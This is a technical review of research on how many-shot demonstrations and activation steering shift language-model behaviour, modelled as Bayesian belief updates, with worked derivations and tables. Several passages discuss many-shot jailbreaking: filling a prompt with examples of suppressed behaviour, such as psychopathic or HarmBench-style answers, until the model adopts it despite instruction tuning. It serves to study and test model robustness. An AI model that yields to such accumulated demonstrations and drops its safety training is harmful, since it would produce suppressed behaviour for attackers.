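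Some newer results contradict all four laws that Arora and colleagues compared. Each law predicts that the probability of the demonstrated answer never falls as demonstrations accumulate. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that on tabular prediction tasks, o3-mini (early 2025) gained about 1.8 percent in accuracy from 8 to 512 demonstrations, but got worse between 64 and 512. GPT-5-mini (later in 2025) gained about 4.7 percent over the full range. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), on a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B went from the best of the tested models at 4 demonstrations to the worst at 128. The same study found steadier gains on open-ended tasks, whose demonstrations have longer answers.

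Accuracy can fall for reasons the laws don't cover, such as trouble with long prompts, which is also why Arora and colleagues cut off the ends of their curves. The effect of demonstration order is a harder problem for the Bayesian scaling law, which treats demonstrations as identical copies and so can't account for it. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to reasoning problems, arranged so that the concepts progressed smoothly. With 64 demonstrations, this ordering raised accuracy on one math task by up to 5.42 percentage points.

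A curve can also fit an average better than it fits the individual tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked five models as they worked for 12 hours on 134 tasks that let them learn from an environment. A sigmoid in the logarithm of time explained at least 99.7 percent of the variance in each model's average curve. The sigmoid fitted individual tasks less well, and the error fell as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

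The same could happen with demonstrations. Suppose that on each prompt a model switches abruptly from one answer to the other, at an N that differs between prompts. The average curve at N is then the share of prompts that have switched by N. If the switching points follow a logistic distribution, the average is an exact sigmoid even though no single prompt's curve is. Its slope would measure how much the switching points vary across prompts rather than how much evidence a demonstration adds. Arora and colleagues average over 50 prompts and Bigelow and colleagues over 100, so single-prompt curves would be a useful check on both.

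### Base and Instruct: a lower prior?

Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law to Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had only pretraining, and to the Instruct version, which has had further training as an assistant. The fitted prior for the HarmBench behavior and for all three personas was lower in Instruct than in Base, but with enough demonstrations the posterior in Instruct still approached its maximum. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them.

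That would fit the belief-update account neatly, since a training method would have moved one term of Bayes' rule and left the other in place. But the remaining fitted parameters changed as well:

| Dataset | K, Base | K, Instruct | P⁺, Base | P⁺, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
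| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The persona rows show P⁺ for one of the two opposite sets of answers. The other set gives 0.53 to 0.63 for Base and 0.98 to 0.99 for Instruct. The researchers interpret P⁺ as task knowledge. From Base to Instruct, it rises from not far above chance to near certainty in the persona data, but falls by more than half on HarmBench. If the parameters are taken literally, instruction tuning changed much more than just the prior.

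Learning speed depends on P⁻ as well as K, because each demonstration adds K·log(P⁺/P⁻) to the log-odds, so the lower K for the personas in Instruct doesn't necessarily mean slower learning. If P⁻ for psychopathy were 0.4 in Base and 0.1 in Instruct, each demonstration would add 0.065 in Base and 0.147 in Instruct, and Instruct would learn faster despite its lower K. A poorly estimated P⁻ would therefore distort the estimate of K.

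The prior can be just as uncertain when the data stop before the curve levels off. Take two models with a floor of 0.05 that gain 0.05 in log-odds per demonstration. The first has a ceiling of 1.0 and prior log-odds of −4, and the second has a ceiling of 0.5 and prior log-odds of −3.25:

| Demonstrations | Ceiling 1.0, prior 0.018 | Ceiling 0.5, prior 0.037 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
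| 20 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| 30 | 0.122 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

One prior is twice the other, but the curves differ by at most half a percentage point through 30 demonstrations. With only those points, an experimenter could attribute the data to a rare task the model knows well or a more common one it knows less well. A short or missing floor creates a similar ambiguity, because a high starting probability can come from a high prior or a high P⁻.

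Arora and colleagues reduce this ambiguity for the personas by fitting psychopathic and non-psychopathic answers together with shared priors. Their synthetic experiments are also somewhat reassuring, because the fitted priors were noisy but roughly matched the uniform mixture in the training data, and K rose when each demonstration was longer. Training on a mixture with unequal shares would have been a stricter test, because a method that is insensitive to the prior might still return nearly uniform values.

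Demonstrations could bring back behavior that instruction tuning had made less likely, at least in this 2024 model, and that finding doesn't depend on these parameters. The claim that only the prior changed is weaker, especially on HarmBench, where the fits are poorest. Testing it properly would require changing the prior deliberately while keeping the demonstrations the same, then checking that the curve shifts sideways without changing its slope, floor or ceiling.

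## Steering as a shift of the prior

Activation steering is a candidate for such a deliberate change, because an experimenter can vary the steering strength m without changing the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues argue that steering changes the prior but not the evidence. In their belief-dynamics model, it adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is a constant they fit for each model and persona. They derive this term algebraically from an account of how a network might store a concept.

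### Deriving a·m

Let v be the activation at the steered layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, v is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept:

v = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Each β measures how strongly its concept is present. Suppose that the later layers compute the persona's probability as a logistic classifier would:

p(c|v) = σ(w·v + b₀)

Here w is a list of weights, w·v is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and v, and b₀ is a constant. The log-odds of the persona are then w·v + b₀. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, where d is the persona's direction, so

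steered log-odds = w·(v + m·d) + b₀ = (w·v + b₀) + m(w·d)

The expression in brackets is the unsteered log-odds, and the remaining term is a·m, where a = w·d. That term does not contain v, so steering adds the same amount after every prompt. If w points along d, a is proportional to the squared length of d. Bigelow and colleagues define a as that squared length in one place and as half of it in another, but the difference does not affect their results because they fit a to the data.

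A constant shift in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. With a·m = 3:

| Unsteered log-odds | Unsteered probability | Steered log-odds | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.999 |

If the experimenter gives no demonstrations and varies only m, the probability is σ(a·m + b), an S-shaped curve that passes 0.5 at m = −b/a. A higher prior shifts the curve left without changing its shape. Bigelow and colleagues found curves of roughly the same shape for traits the model claims more readily, such as an interest in science.

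### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, that the directions of different concepts are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), that the readout weights w point along d, and that the steering vector is close to d. Only the linear readout is necessary for a constant shift. If the steering vector and w point in somewhat different directions, a is smaller but still constant. If they are at right angles, a is zero and steering has no effect. Near-orthogonality prevents other concepts from affecting the persona's log-odds and prevents steering toward the persona from changing those concepts.

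The linear readout is a strong assumption because twenty nonlinear layers follow layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Together, these layers would have to act on v like one weighted sum, with the same weights for every prompt. Otherwise, the same vector could add 3 to the log-odds after one prompt and 1 after another.

The persona's answers to the Yes/No questions are evenly split, so a successful vector has to raise the probability of "Yes" after some statements and "No" after others. It therefore cannot shift the log-odds of the word "Yes" by the same amount on every question. It can shift only the persona's log-odds uniformly, and the later layers must then combine the persona with the statement to choose the right word.

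The fourth assumption depends on how the experimenter makes the vector. A difference of means contains the direction of every concept whose average strength differs between the two sets of activations, so it isolates the persona only if nothing else differs. The balanced answers help because the difference between "Yes" and "No" enters with opposite signs in the two halves of the dataset and should largely cancel.

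An exploratory experiment gives some reason to doubt that the recipe finds one fixed direction. Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the psychopathy vector for Llama-3.1-8B with demonstrations placed before the question. The first demonstration made the vector much longer and sharply reduced its cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) to the original. When they rescaled the new vectors to the original length, the vectors steered the model less effectively than the original. If the persona had the same direction in every context and the recipe isolated it, the vectors should have pointed the same way. The researchers don't explain this result.

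### A prior or a packet of evidence

With steering, the log-odds have three parts:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log Bayes factor + a·m

The sum is the same whether a·m is grouped with the first term, as a change in the prior, or with the second, as a fixed amount of evidence. If each demonstration adds 2.25, as in the earlier example without a discount, then a·m = 4.5 is equivalent to two demonstrations. When there are only two concepts with fixed likelihoods, each update depends only on the current log-odds and the new evidence, so the two descriptions also agree on every later update.

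Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior because the shift does not depend on the input. In their example, a vector for happiness should make a model's output happier even when the input is not happy. They call the result an unnormalized prior, but it is easy to normalize when there are only two concepts. For example, a prior of 0.018 has log-odds of −4, and adding a·m = 3 raises the log-odds to −1, which corresponds to a prior of 0.27.

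Steering's independence from the input is a weaker reason to call it a shift of the prior than it may seem. Suppose a user puts the same two demonstrations at the start of every prompt. If examples are independent, these two add the same constant to the log-odds whatever follows them, yet they are plainly evidence. One could equally call the belief after those two demonstrations the prior for the rest of the prompt, so whether they count as evidence or as part of the prior depends on whether the prior is defined before or after them.

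The evidence discount makes part of the distinction testable. If steering acted like n₀ additional demonstrations, the discount would apply to the combined total, and the evidence term would become γ(N + n₀)^(1−α). With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, sixteen additional demonstrations would add 4 to the log-odds of an empty prompt, but only 0.9 if the prompt already contained 64 demonstrations. A change in the prior would add 4 in both cases. A constant shift would therefore be evidence against steering acting like extra demonstrations, but it would not rule out steering adding evidence that is not discounted.

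### The range in which the curve is sigmoidal

Bigelow and colleagues tested 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, including 21 between −1 and 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. For the other two personas, a moral nihilist and one who believes that life has no meaning, the range was −1.5 to 1.5. After many demonstrations, the probability was near its ceiling at every strength in these ranges.

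Between strengths of −1 and 1, the probability changed almost linearly, so the evidence for an S-shape comes from the bends outside that interval. Eight of the tested strengths lie there for the first three personas, but only two for the nihilist ones. The researchers also restricted their main discussion to strengths at which the probability keeps moving in one direction, which excludes the data that would fit a sigmoid worst. The model curves they plot against strength are fits to all the data in this range, not held-out predictions. The sigmoid describes the response well within this range, but this is a lenient test.

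At larger steering strengths, the probability drifted toward 0.5, even after many demonstrations, whereas the formula predicts it will approach 1 for positive m and 0 for negative m. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to strong steering pushing the activation outside the region where the linear readout applies.

A model that ignores the statement scores 0.5 on average, whether it always outputs "Yes" or gives even odds every time, so an average of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the model is undecided about each question. Separate curves for the two halves of the dataset would distinguish the two cases.

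The curve for narcissism broke down at larger strengths than the curves for the other personas. Small strengths also had less effect, and the persona needed more demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism data carry a weaker signal. A shorter steering vector wouldn't explain the need for more demonstrations, but it would explain the other two observations equally well, because the network receives only the product m·d of strength and vector. For the same reason, a range of −3 to 3 for one persona isn't necessarily wider than −1.5 to 1.5 for another.

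The researchers chose the layer for each model by steering every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, after a single demonstration. In each model, one layer stood out. They ask whether the belief is localized there, but the search cannot settle this because a layer that does little at a strength of 1 might respond at 5.

In phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues offer several explanations: the model may represent the belief nonlinearly, the method may have produced a poor vector, or the model may not represent the concept distinctly enough for any vector to capture it. The belief-dynamics model can fit this result by setting a to zero. It describes how steering behaves in language models where it works, but does not predict which models those will be.

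### Tokens that rise and then fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of steering strength in a simplified language model. The derivation assumes only that the steering vector is a difference of means, not that it is the true direction of a concept.

In this model, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens of just one concept. A token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after a context of another concept. The network has a separate, freely adjustable embedding for each context, decodes it linearly into token probabilities, and has learned the training data perfectly.

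Each token z then has a score, s(z). This is its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting contexts. The score is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Steering with strength m multiplies each token's probability by e^(m·s(z)) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_m(z|x) = p(z|x)e^(m·s(z)) / Σ p(z′|x)e^(m·s(z′))

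The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change by m times the difference between their scores, whatever the context. This shift is linear and input-independent, as in the belief-dynamics model, but it applies to tokens. It could not produce the Yes/No results, because it would push "Yes" in the same direction after every statement. Those results depend on the nonlinear layers that the simplified model omits.

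The theorem about token probabilities is less intuitive. As m increases, the probability of almost every token rises to a single peak and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest score always rise, and only those with the lowest always fall. Tokens of the target concept peak at larger strengths than other tokens. A token gains probability as long as its score is above the current average, and steering keeps raising that average until it exceeds every score except the highest.

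A small invented example shows the pattern. "Cruel" and "harsh" belong to the target concept and have scores of 3 and 2, and "kind" has a score of 0:

| Strength m | "cruel" | "harsh" | "kind" | Target concept | Log-odds of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.34 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
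| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 7.5 |

"Harsh" rises and falls while the concept as a whole becomes steadily more probable. By the second theorem, the log-odds of a concept change at a rate equal to the average score of its own tokens minus the average score of all other tokens. For the target concept this rate is always positive, so its probability follows a rising, roughly sigmoidal curve. The rate need not be constant, and in the example it starts at 2.2 and approaches 3 as "cruel" displaces "harsh". The averages also depend on which tokens the context already favors, so the slope can differ between prompts. So even in this idealized model, a·m is only an approximation when a concept's tokens have unequal scores.

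If a concept contains neither the highest- nor the lowest-scoring tokens, its probability goes to zero under strong steering in either direction. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues comment that the probability returns to its unsteered value, but their proof gives zero.) The belief-dynamics model cannot represent a probability that falls in both directions, because it combines all the alternatives to the persona into one complement.

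Another theorem shows that, near m = 0, the average loss on the training text grows with m², so even slight steering makes a perfectly trained model a worse predictor. The log-odds formula has no term for this increase in loss.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a linear shift cannot continue indefinitely in real transformers, because these networks normalize their activations, which limits the activations' size before the output. As m grows, the steering vector outweighs everything else, and the output approaches a distribution that depends on the vector but not on the prompt. This would fit the drift to 0.5 in the persona experiments.

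They tested the predictions on eleven models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and lying. Steering early layers still made individual tokens rise and fall, but those tokens were less often related to the concept. Scores computed at the final layer identified the tokens that dominated at large steering strengths, but scores from intermediate layers generally did not. A linear readout would be most accurate at the final layer because no other layers follow it.

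The evidence for a sigmoidal concept curve is more mixed. At each steering strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false" but do not give a count. Curves for lying were less clean than those for joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. Some irregularities came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, it produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil, so the curve rose too early. Giving the judge more precise instructions removed much of this early rise.

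The usual instructions required the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a model could score near 1 at steering strengths where it could no longer answer a question. This may be why many of these curves level off at a high value, while the persona curves return to chance.

### Preference and utility

The probability of the persona's answer alone may not show whether the model is still doing the task. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates preference from utility. Given a prompt with two matched answers, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite, preference is the model's tendency toward the first answer over the second. Utility is its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer of either kind. A positive restaurant review and a negative one differ in preference, while a string of random words has low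 utility even if it includes "wonderful".

If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the two answers, the definitions are:

- Preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)
- Utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

These invented values show how they can separate:

| Steering | P₊ | P₋ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.96 | −3.9 | 3.9 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
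| Strong | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.1 | −3.2 |

Preference is highest in the last row, although the model gives either of the two answers only 4 percent of the time. The utility measure suits Yes/No questions better than open-ended writing, where any other good review would lower the score.

Xu and colleagues steered two of the models Bigelow and colleagues had used, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at the same layers, with psychopathy as one of their test cases. They also found that preference log-odds grew roughly linearly at small steering strengths, but at larger strengths the curve bent and then leveled off. Utility was generally highest near zero strength, declined as strength increased in either direction, and eventually stabilized.

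On the psychopathy questions, unsteered models matched the persona 50 percent of the time. A difference-of-means vector raised this to only 53 percent in Gemma and 55 percent in Qwen, while vectors optimized by training reached 88 to 99 percent. Log-odds can grow smoothly without changing many answers, because an answer changes only when its log-odds cross zero. The gap between the two kinds of vector also suggests that a difference of means may be some distance from the most effective direction for controlling the persona.

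To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that normal activations occupy a limited region and that later layers work reliably only within it. A validity factor D(m), between 0 and 1, falls as steering moves the activation out of that region:

- Preference log-odds = (a·m + u)·D(m) + b₁
- Utility log-odds = t·D(m) + b₂

Here u and t are the unsteered activation's contributions to preference and utility, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. At small strengths, D(m) is close to 1, so the first formula reduces to the linear shift.

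At larger steering magnitudes, D(m) multiplies u as well, so steering weakens the influence of the prompt. Take a = 1.5, m = 4, D(m) = 0.5 and b₁ = 0, with D equal to 1 before steering. A prompt with u = −4 moves from −4 to 1, a gain of 5. A prompt with u = 4 moves from 4 to 5, a gain of 1. Because the same vector shifts the two prompts by different amounts, steering no longer works like a change in the prior.

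The preference formula explained more than 95 percent of the variance in most settings, but it is very flexible. Its nine parameters are a, u, b₁ and the six in D(m), three for positive strengths and three for negative ones. The researchers also refitted it to their test questions instead of predicting those results from the training questions. The close fits show that the formula can describe the curves, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism behind it.

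Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they changed the network's weights and scaled the change by m. One of their methods, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), multiplies the incoming activation by a small trained matrix, so the change it makes depends on the input. Preference still grew roughly linearly at small strengths, as any smooth response does close enough to zero. The argument for calling the shift a change in the prior depends on the shift being the same for every prompt, and a straight line in m is no evidence of this. Testing it requires varying the prompt and the strength together.

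## Adding the two terms: crossover points and abrupt change

To predict what happens when the prompt and the steering strength vary together, Bigelow and colleagues add the steering term and the evidence term to the prior log-odds b:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The logistic function converts the sum into the probability of the persona. For a given model and persona, the same four fitted numbers (a, b, γ and α) must work for every combination of steering strength m and demonstration count N.

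### Where the persona overtakes its complement

The crossover point N* is the number of demonstrations at which the log-odds reach zero. Setting the sum to zero gives

γ(N*)^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

At the crossover, the evidence cancels the steered prior, a·m + b. If the steered prior is negative, there is exactly one crossover, because the evidence grows from zero without limit (for positive γ and α below 1). If the steered prior is zero or positive, the persona is already at least as probable as its complement before the first demonstration, so no positive crossover exists. The sign matters when using the formula because with α = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2, and squaring a negative bracket gives a positive number that is not a crossover.

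The next table uses the earlier illustrative values, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and adds a = 1.5.

| Steering strength m | Steered prior log-odds | Crossover point N* | Probability after 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5.5 | 30.25 | 0.18 |
| 0 | −4 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 6.25 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.95 |

A crossover at 6.25 means the seventh demonstration is the first to make the persona more probable than its complement. No positive crossover exists when m is 2.67 or higher. At m = −5, N* is 132, so an experiment that stopped at 128 demonstrations would miss the crossover.

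According to the formula, negative steering can delay the persona but never prevent it. Bigelow and colleagues see N* as a concrete prediction for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of behavior that training had suppressed. If the formula held for any number of examples, steering against a behavior would only increase how many an attacker needs. The attack would fail only if that many examples did not fit in the prompt.

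### How many demonstrations a unit of steering replaces

In the table, raising m from −1 to 0 reduces the number of demonstrations needed by 14.25, raising it from 0 to 1 reduces it by 9.75, and raising it from 1 to 2 reduces it by 5.25. Each step adds 1.5 to the log-odds, but the evidence discount makes later demonstrations add less, so it takes more of them to add 1.5 near the thirtieth than near the fifth.

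After N demonstrations, each additional one adds about γ(1−α)N^(−α) to the log-odds. Steering therefore replaces demonstrations at a rate of aN^α/[γ(1−α)] per unit of m. In the example, this rate is 3√N, or 12 per unit at N = 16 and 3 per unit at N = 1. Raising m from 0 to 1 replaces fewer than 12 demonstrations because the rate falls as N falls.

Without a discount (α = 0), the rate would be the same everywhere. The crossover points in the plane of m and N form the phase boundary, which would then be a straight line. With α = 0.5, the boundary is part of a parabola. Plotting N^(1−α) instead of N makes it straight for any α.

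### Why the change can look abrupt

The probability p changes at p(1−p) times the rate at which the log-odds change. At the crossover, p is 0.5 and this factor is 1/4. Against ln N, the natural logarithm of the number of demonstrations, the log-odds rise at a rate of γ(1−α)N^(1−α), and at the crossover γN^(1−α) equals |a·m + b|. So

slope at the crossover, against ln N = (1−α)|a·m + b|/4

If two personas differ only in their priors, the one with the lower prior crosses later and more steeply on this axis. Other axes give different results:

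| Steering strength m | Slope against ln N | Slope against N | Slope against √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

A lower prior makes the change more sudden on a log N axis but more gradual on a linear N axis. On a √N axis, the slopes are all equal. At m = −1, where the prior is lower, the probability climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between about 11 and 59 demonstrations. At m = 1, it makes the same climb between 0.1 and 22 demonstrations. The first climb takes more than twice as many demonstrations, but only 2.4 doublings of N compared with nearly 8 for the second.

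The choice of axis also matters in research on training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work revealed abrupt transitions by plotting training compute on a logarithmic scale, whereas its own transition is visible on a linear scale. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) mentions that researchers also disagree about whether larger models really gain abilities suddenly or only appear to because of the metric used.

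The vertical axis matters as much. This is the m = −1 curve at successive doublings:

| Demonstrations N | Log-odds −5.5 + √N | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.7 | 0.06 |
| 16 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 5.8 | 0.997 |

Between 16 and 64 demonstrations, the persona goes from unlikely to dominant, but the log-odds rise smoothly. The thirtieth demonstration adds 0.092 to the log-odds, and the thirty-first, which takes the persona past even odds, adds 0.091. The last doubling of the number of demonstrations adds more to the log-odds than any earlier one, but it adds only 0.07 to the probability, which is already close to 1.

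A user who always takes the model's more probable answer would see a real jump, because a change in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the answer. The jump comes from the rule for choosing an answer, since the belief itself hardly changes.

As m varies, the slope of the probability at the crossover is a/4, or 0.375 per unit of m in the example, for any number of demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues describe sudden and dramatic shifts in behavior from slight changes in the controls. With 16 demonstrations, moving m from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 0.18 to 0.82. But it is hard to say whether that change in m is slight without comparing the added vector with the activation it alters, because the size of a unit of m depends on the length of the steering vector.

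### What "phase" means

Bigelow and colleagues use "phase" to mean a region of the plane where the persona is more probable than its complement, or the reverse. The two regions meet at the line where the log-odds are zero, and the formula is smooth across that line.

A phase transition in physics is a stricter notion. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, defines it as a discontinuity in a quantity such as the free energy, which is computed from the logarithm of the sum that normalizes the probabilities of all a system's configurations. In a first-order transition, the free energy per particle is continuous but has a kink. In a second-order one, the kink is in its first derivative. Neither can occur in a system with finitely many configurations and a smooth energy function, because a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. The discontinuity appears only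 in the limit of infinitely many particles. A freezing bucket of water is finite, but with some 10²⁵ molecules its jump is so sharp that the difference does not matter in practice. (*Less is Different* (2011) cautions that the argument for needing an infinite limit is not a rigorous theorem.)

The belief-dynamics model has only two configurations, the persona and its complement. With log-odds z, the normalizing sum is 1 + e^z, and its logarithm is smooth everywhere, including at z = 0. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) attributes physical transitions to the collective behavior of many interacting parts, which the formula does not contain. The model is more like a finite system that only approximates a transition. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) studies a statistical model of language built from random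 grammars and finds true transitions in the limit of large size but smooth crossovers in finite systems.

One can nevertheless make the formula approach a discontinuity. Writing L for |a·m + b|, the log-odds for a negative steered prior become

log-odds = L × [(N/N*)^(1−α) − 1]

L acts somewhat like the size of a physical system, in that the curve gets steeper as L increases and becomes a step as L grows without limit. With α = 0.5 and L = 4, the probability is 0.24 at half the crossover count and 0.84 at twice that count. With L = 40, the probabilities at those two points are 0.000008 and 0.9999999. But L = 40 means a prior probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and, with γ = 1, a crossover at 1,600 demonstrations. For the persona to cross within 128 demonstrations, L can be at most 11.3, which gives probabilities of 0.04 and 0.99 at the same two points, so the curve is steep but still far from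 a discontinuity.

Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) applies it to any abrupt change in a behavior or metric of interest. The persona curves may meet that standard, depending on the choice of axis.

A more exact match comes from Bayesian statistics. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, say that a transition occurs at the sample size where one region of a network's possible weights overtakes another in posterior probability. They studied a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions. With few training examples, the posterior favors weights arranged as a pentagon, a simpler solution with a higher loss. With more examples, it favors a hexagon. The theory predicted the switch near 600 examples,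 and samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

The same kind of swap happens at N*, with demonstrations in place of training examples and two concepts in place of two regions of weights. Chen and colleagues mention transitions that occur when a parameter of the prior changes, but do not study them. If steering shifts the prior, crossing the boundary by changing m at a fixed N would be such a transition.

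### What additivity rules out

Because the terms add, steering cannot change how much a demonstration shifts the log-odds, so the gap in log-odds between two steering strengths must be the same at every N. The same gap in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts at different N (in the example, moving m from 0 to 1 adds 0.32 after 16 demonstrations and 0.01 after 64), so a test for an interaction between steering and demonstrations has to use log-odds.

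An interaction would add a term such as δ·m·N^(1−α), making the evidence coefficient γ + δm. With δ = 0.25, the crossover would fall at 4 demonstrations instead of 6.25 for m = 1, and at 54 instead of 30 for m = −1. The curve without steering and the curve without demonstrations would not change, so an experimenter who tested the two methods separately could not detect the interaction.

Such a result would refute the claim that steering changes only the prior, but not necessarily Bayesian updating in general. If the vector made the complement less likely to give the persona's answers, each demonstration would be stronger evidence for the persona, and Bayes' rule would give a larger update. Two alternatives from the previous section predict an interaction: steering that acts like extra demonstrations under a shared discount, and the validity factor of Xu and colleagues.

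On a plot of probability against m, more demonstrations should shift the curve sideways without changing its steepness. Sixteen demonstrations move the midpoint from m = 2.67 to m = 0. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that shifting a nearly straight segment sideways leaves its slope unchanged, so a slope measured over a narrow range can't reveal the shift. The range must be wide enough to locate the curve as well as measure its steepness. The same paper cites earlier work showing that a steering vector's effectiveness changes with the model's context. The contexts in that work included instructions that named the steered trait, which also changed the starting propensity, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict additivity.

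Another difficulty is that Bigelow and colleagues derive a constant shift in log-odds for individual inputs and for whole populations, but fit the formula to average probabilities. Take two prompts with log-odds of −4 and 4, whose average probability is 0.5. Adding 1.5 to each raises the average to 0.536, a shift of only 0.14 in log-odds. If both prompts had started at zero, the log-odds of the average would have shifted by the full 1.5. So if prompts disagree more at some demonstration counts than at others, the averages can show an interaction that no single prompt has, or hide one that every prompt has.

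With those precautions, any of these observations would count against the formula:

- The log-odds gap between two steering strengths widens or narrows as demonstrations accumulate.
- At a fixed number of demonstrations, equal steps in m change the log-odds by unequal amounts.
- The phase boundary bends when plotted against N^(1−α), with α taken from the unsteered curve.
- Further demonstrations of the persona make its answer less probable. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports something similar for very specific targets, where adding examples, up to 16, sometimes made control worse. Its tests cover more than Yes/No persona questions, however, so this is only a warning sign.
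- Under some fixed negative steering strength, the persona's probability levels off below 0.5 however long the prompt gets.

The experimenter should choose the range of steering strengths before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could exclude any reversal by choosing a range that leaves it out. The formula also assumes that the steering vector is applied the whole time the model reads the demonstrations. As Li and colleagues note, one-shot steering does not meet this assumption, so the model would not be refuted if the formula failed in that case.

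## Experiments that vary demonstrations and steering together

Bigelow and colleagues tested whether the effects of demonstrations and steering add together by varying the number of demonstrations and the steering strength on a grid. They posted the study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026, and ICML accepted it that year.

### The grid and the fit

The five persona datasets come from a public collection of model-written questions, with 1,000 statements for each persona. Psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism make up the "dark triad" of personality traits, and earlier experiments on many-shot jailbreaking had used them. Bigelow and colleagues included the two nihilist personas, which are not necessarily harmful, as arbitrary examples of behavior that assistant training suppresses.

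The researchers tested every demonstration count from 0 to 8 and then more widely spaced counts up to 128, for 25 in all. For each combination of count and steering strength, they drew 100 random sequences of demonstrations, put a random question after each, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They ran the models with weights rounded to 4 bits for efficiency.

These averages contain some sampling noise. If the probability is close to 0 on half of the prompts and close to 1 on the other half, the average of 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, so even a perfect formula's predictions would differ from the measured averages by several percentage points in some cells.

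The fit uses 29 of the 33 tested strengths, so each pair of model and dataset contributes 29 × 25 = 725 averages. The paper does not list the four omitted strengths, but they may be −10, −5, 5 and 10. If so, the fit includes strengths up to 3 for the nihilist personas, although Llama-3.1-8B followed the S-shaped curve for those personas only up to 1.5. That would make the test harder for the formula to pass.

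For each grid, the researchers chose the values of a, b, γ and α that minimized the cross-entropy, which penalizes confident errors most heavily. The personas become dominant after relatively few demonstrations, leaving long plateaus near a probability of 1. To keep these plateaus from dominating the fit, the researchers sorted the demonstration counts into 15 logarithmic bins and weighted the loss by bin.

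They then tested the formula on data it had not been fitted to. They divided the 29 steering strengths into ten folds, nine with three neighboring strengths and one with two. For each fold, they fitted the four parameters to the other strengths and predicted the results for the omitted ones at all 25 demonstration counts. This is a stricter test than omitting strengths at random, which would usually leave an almost identical strength in the fitting data.

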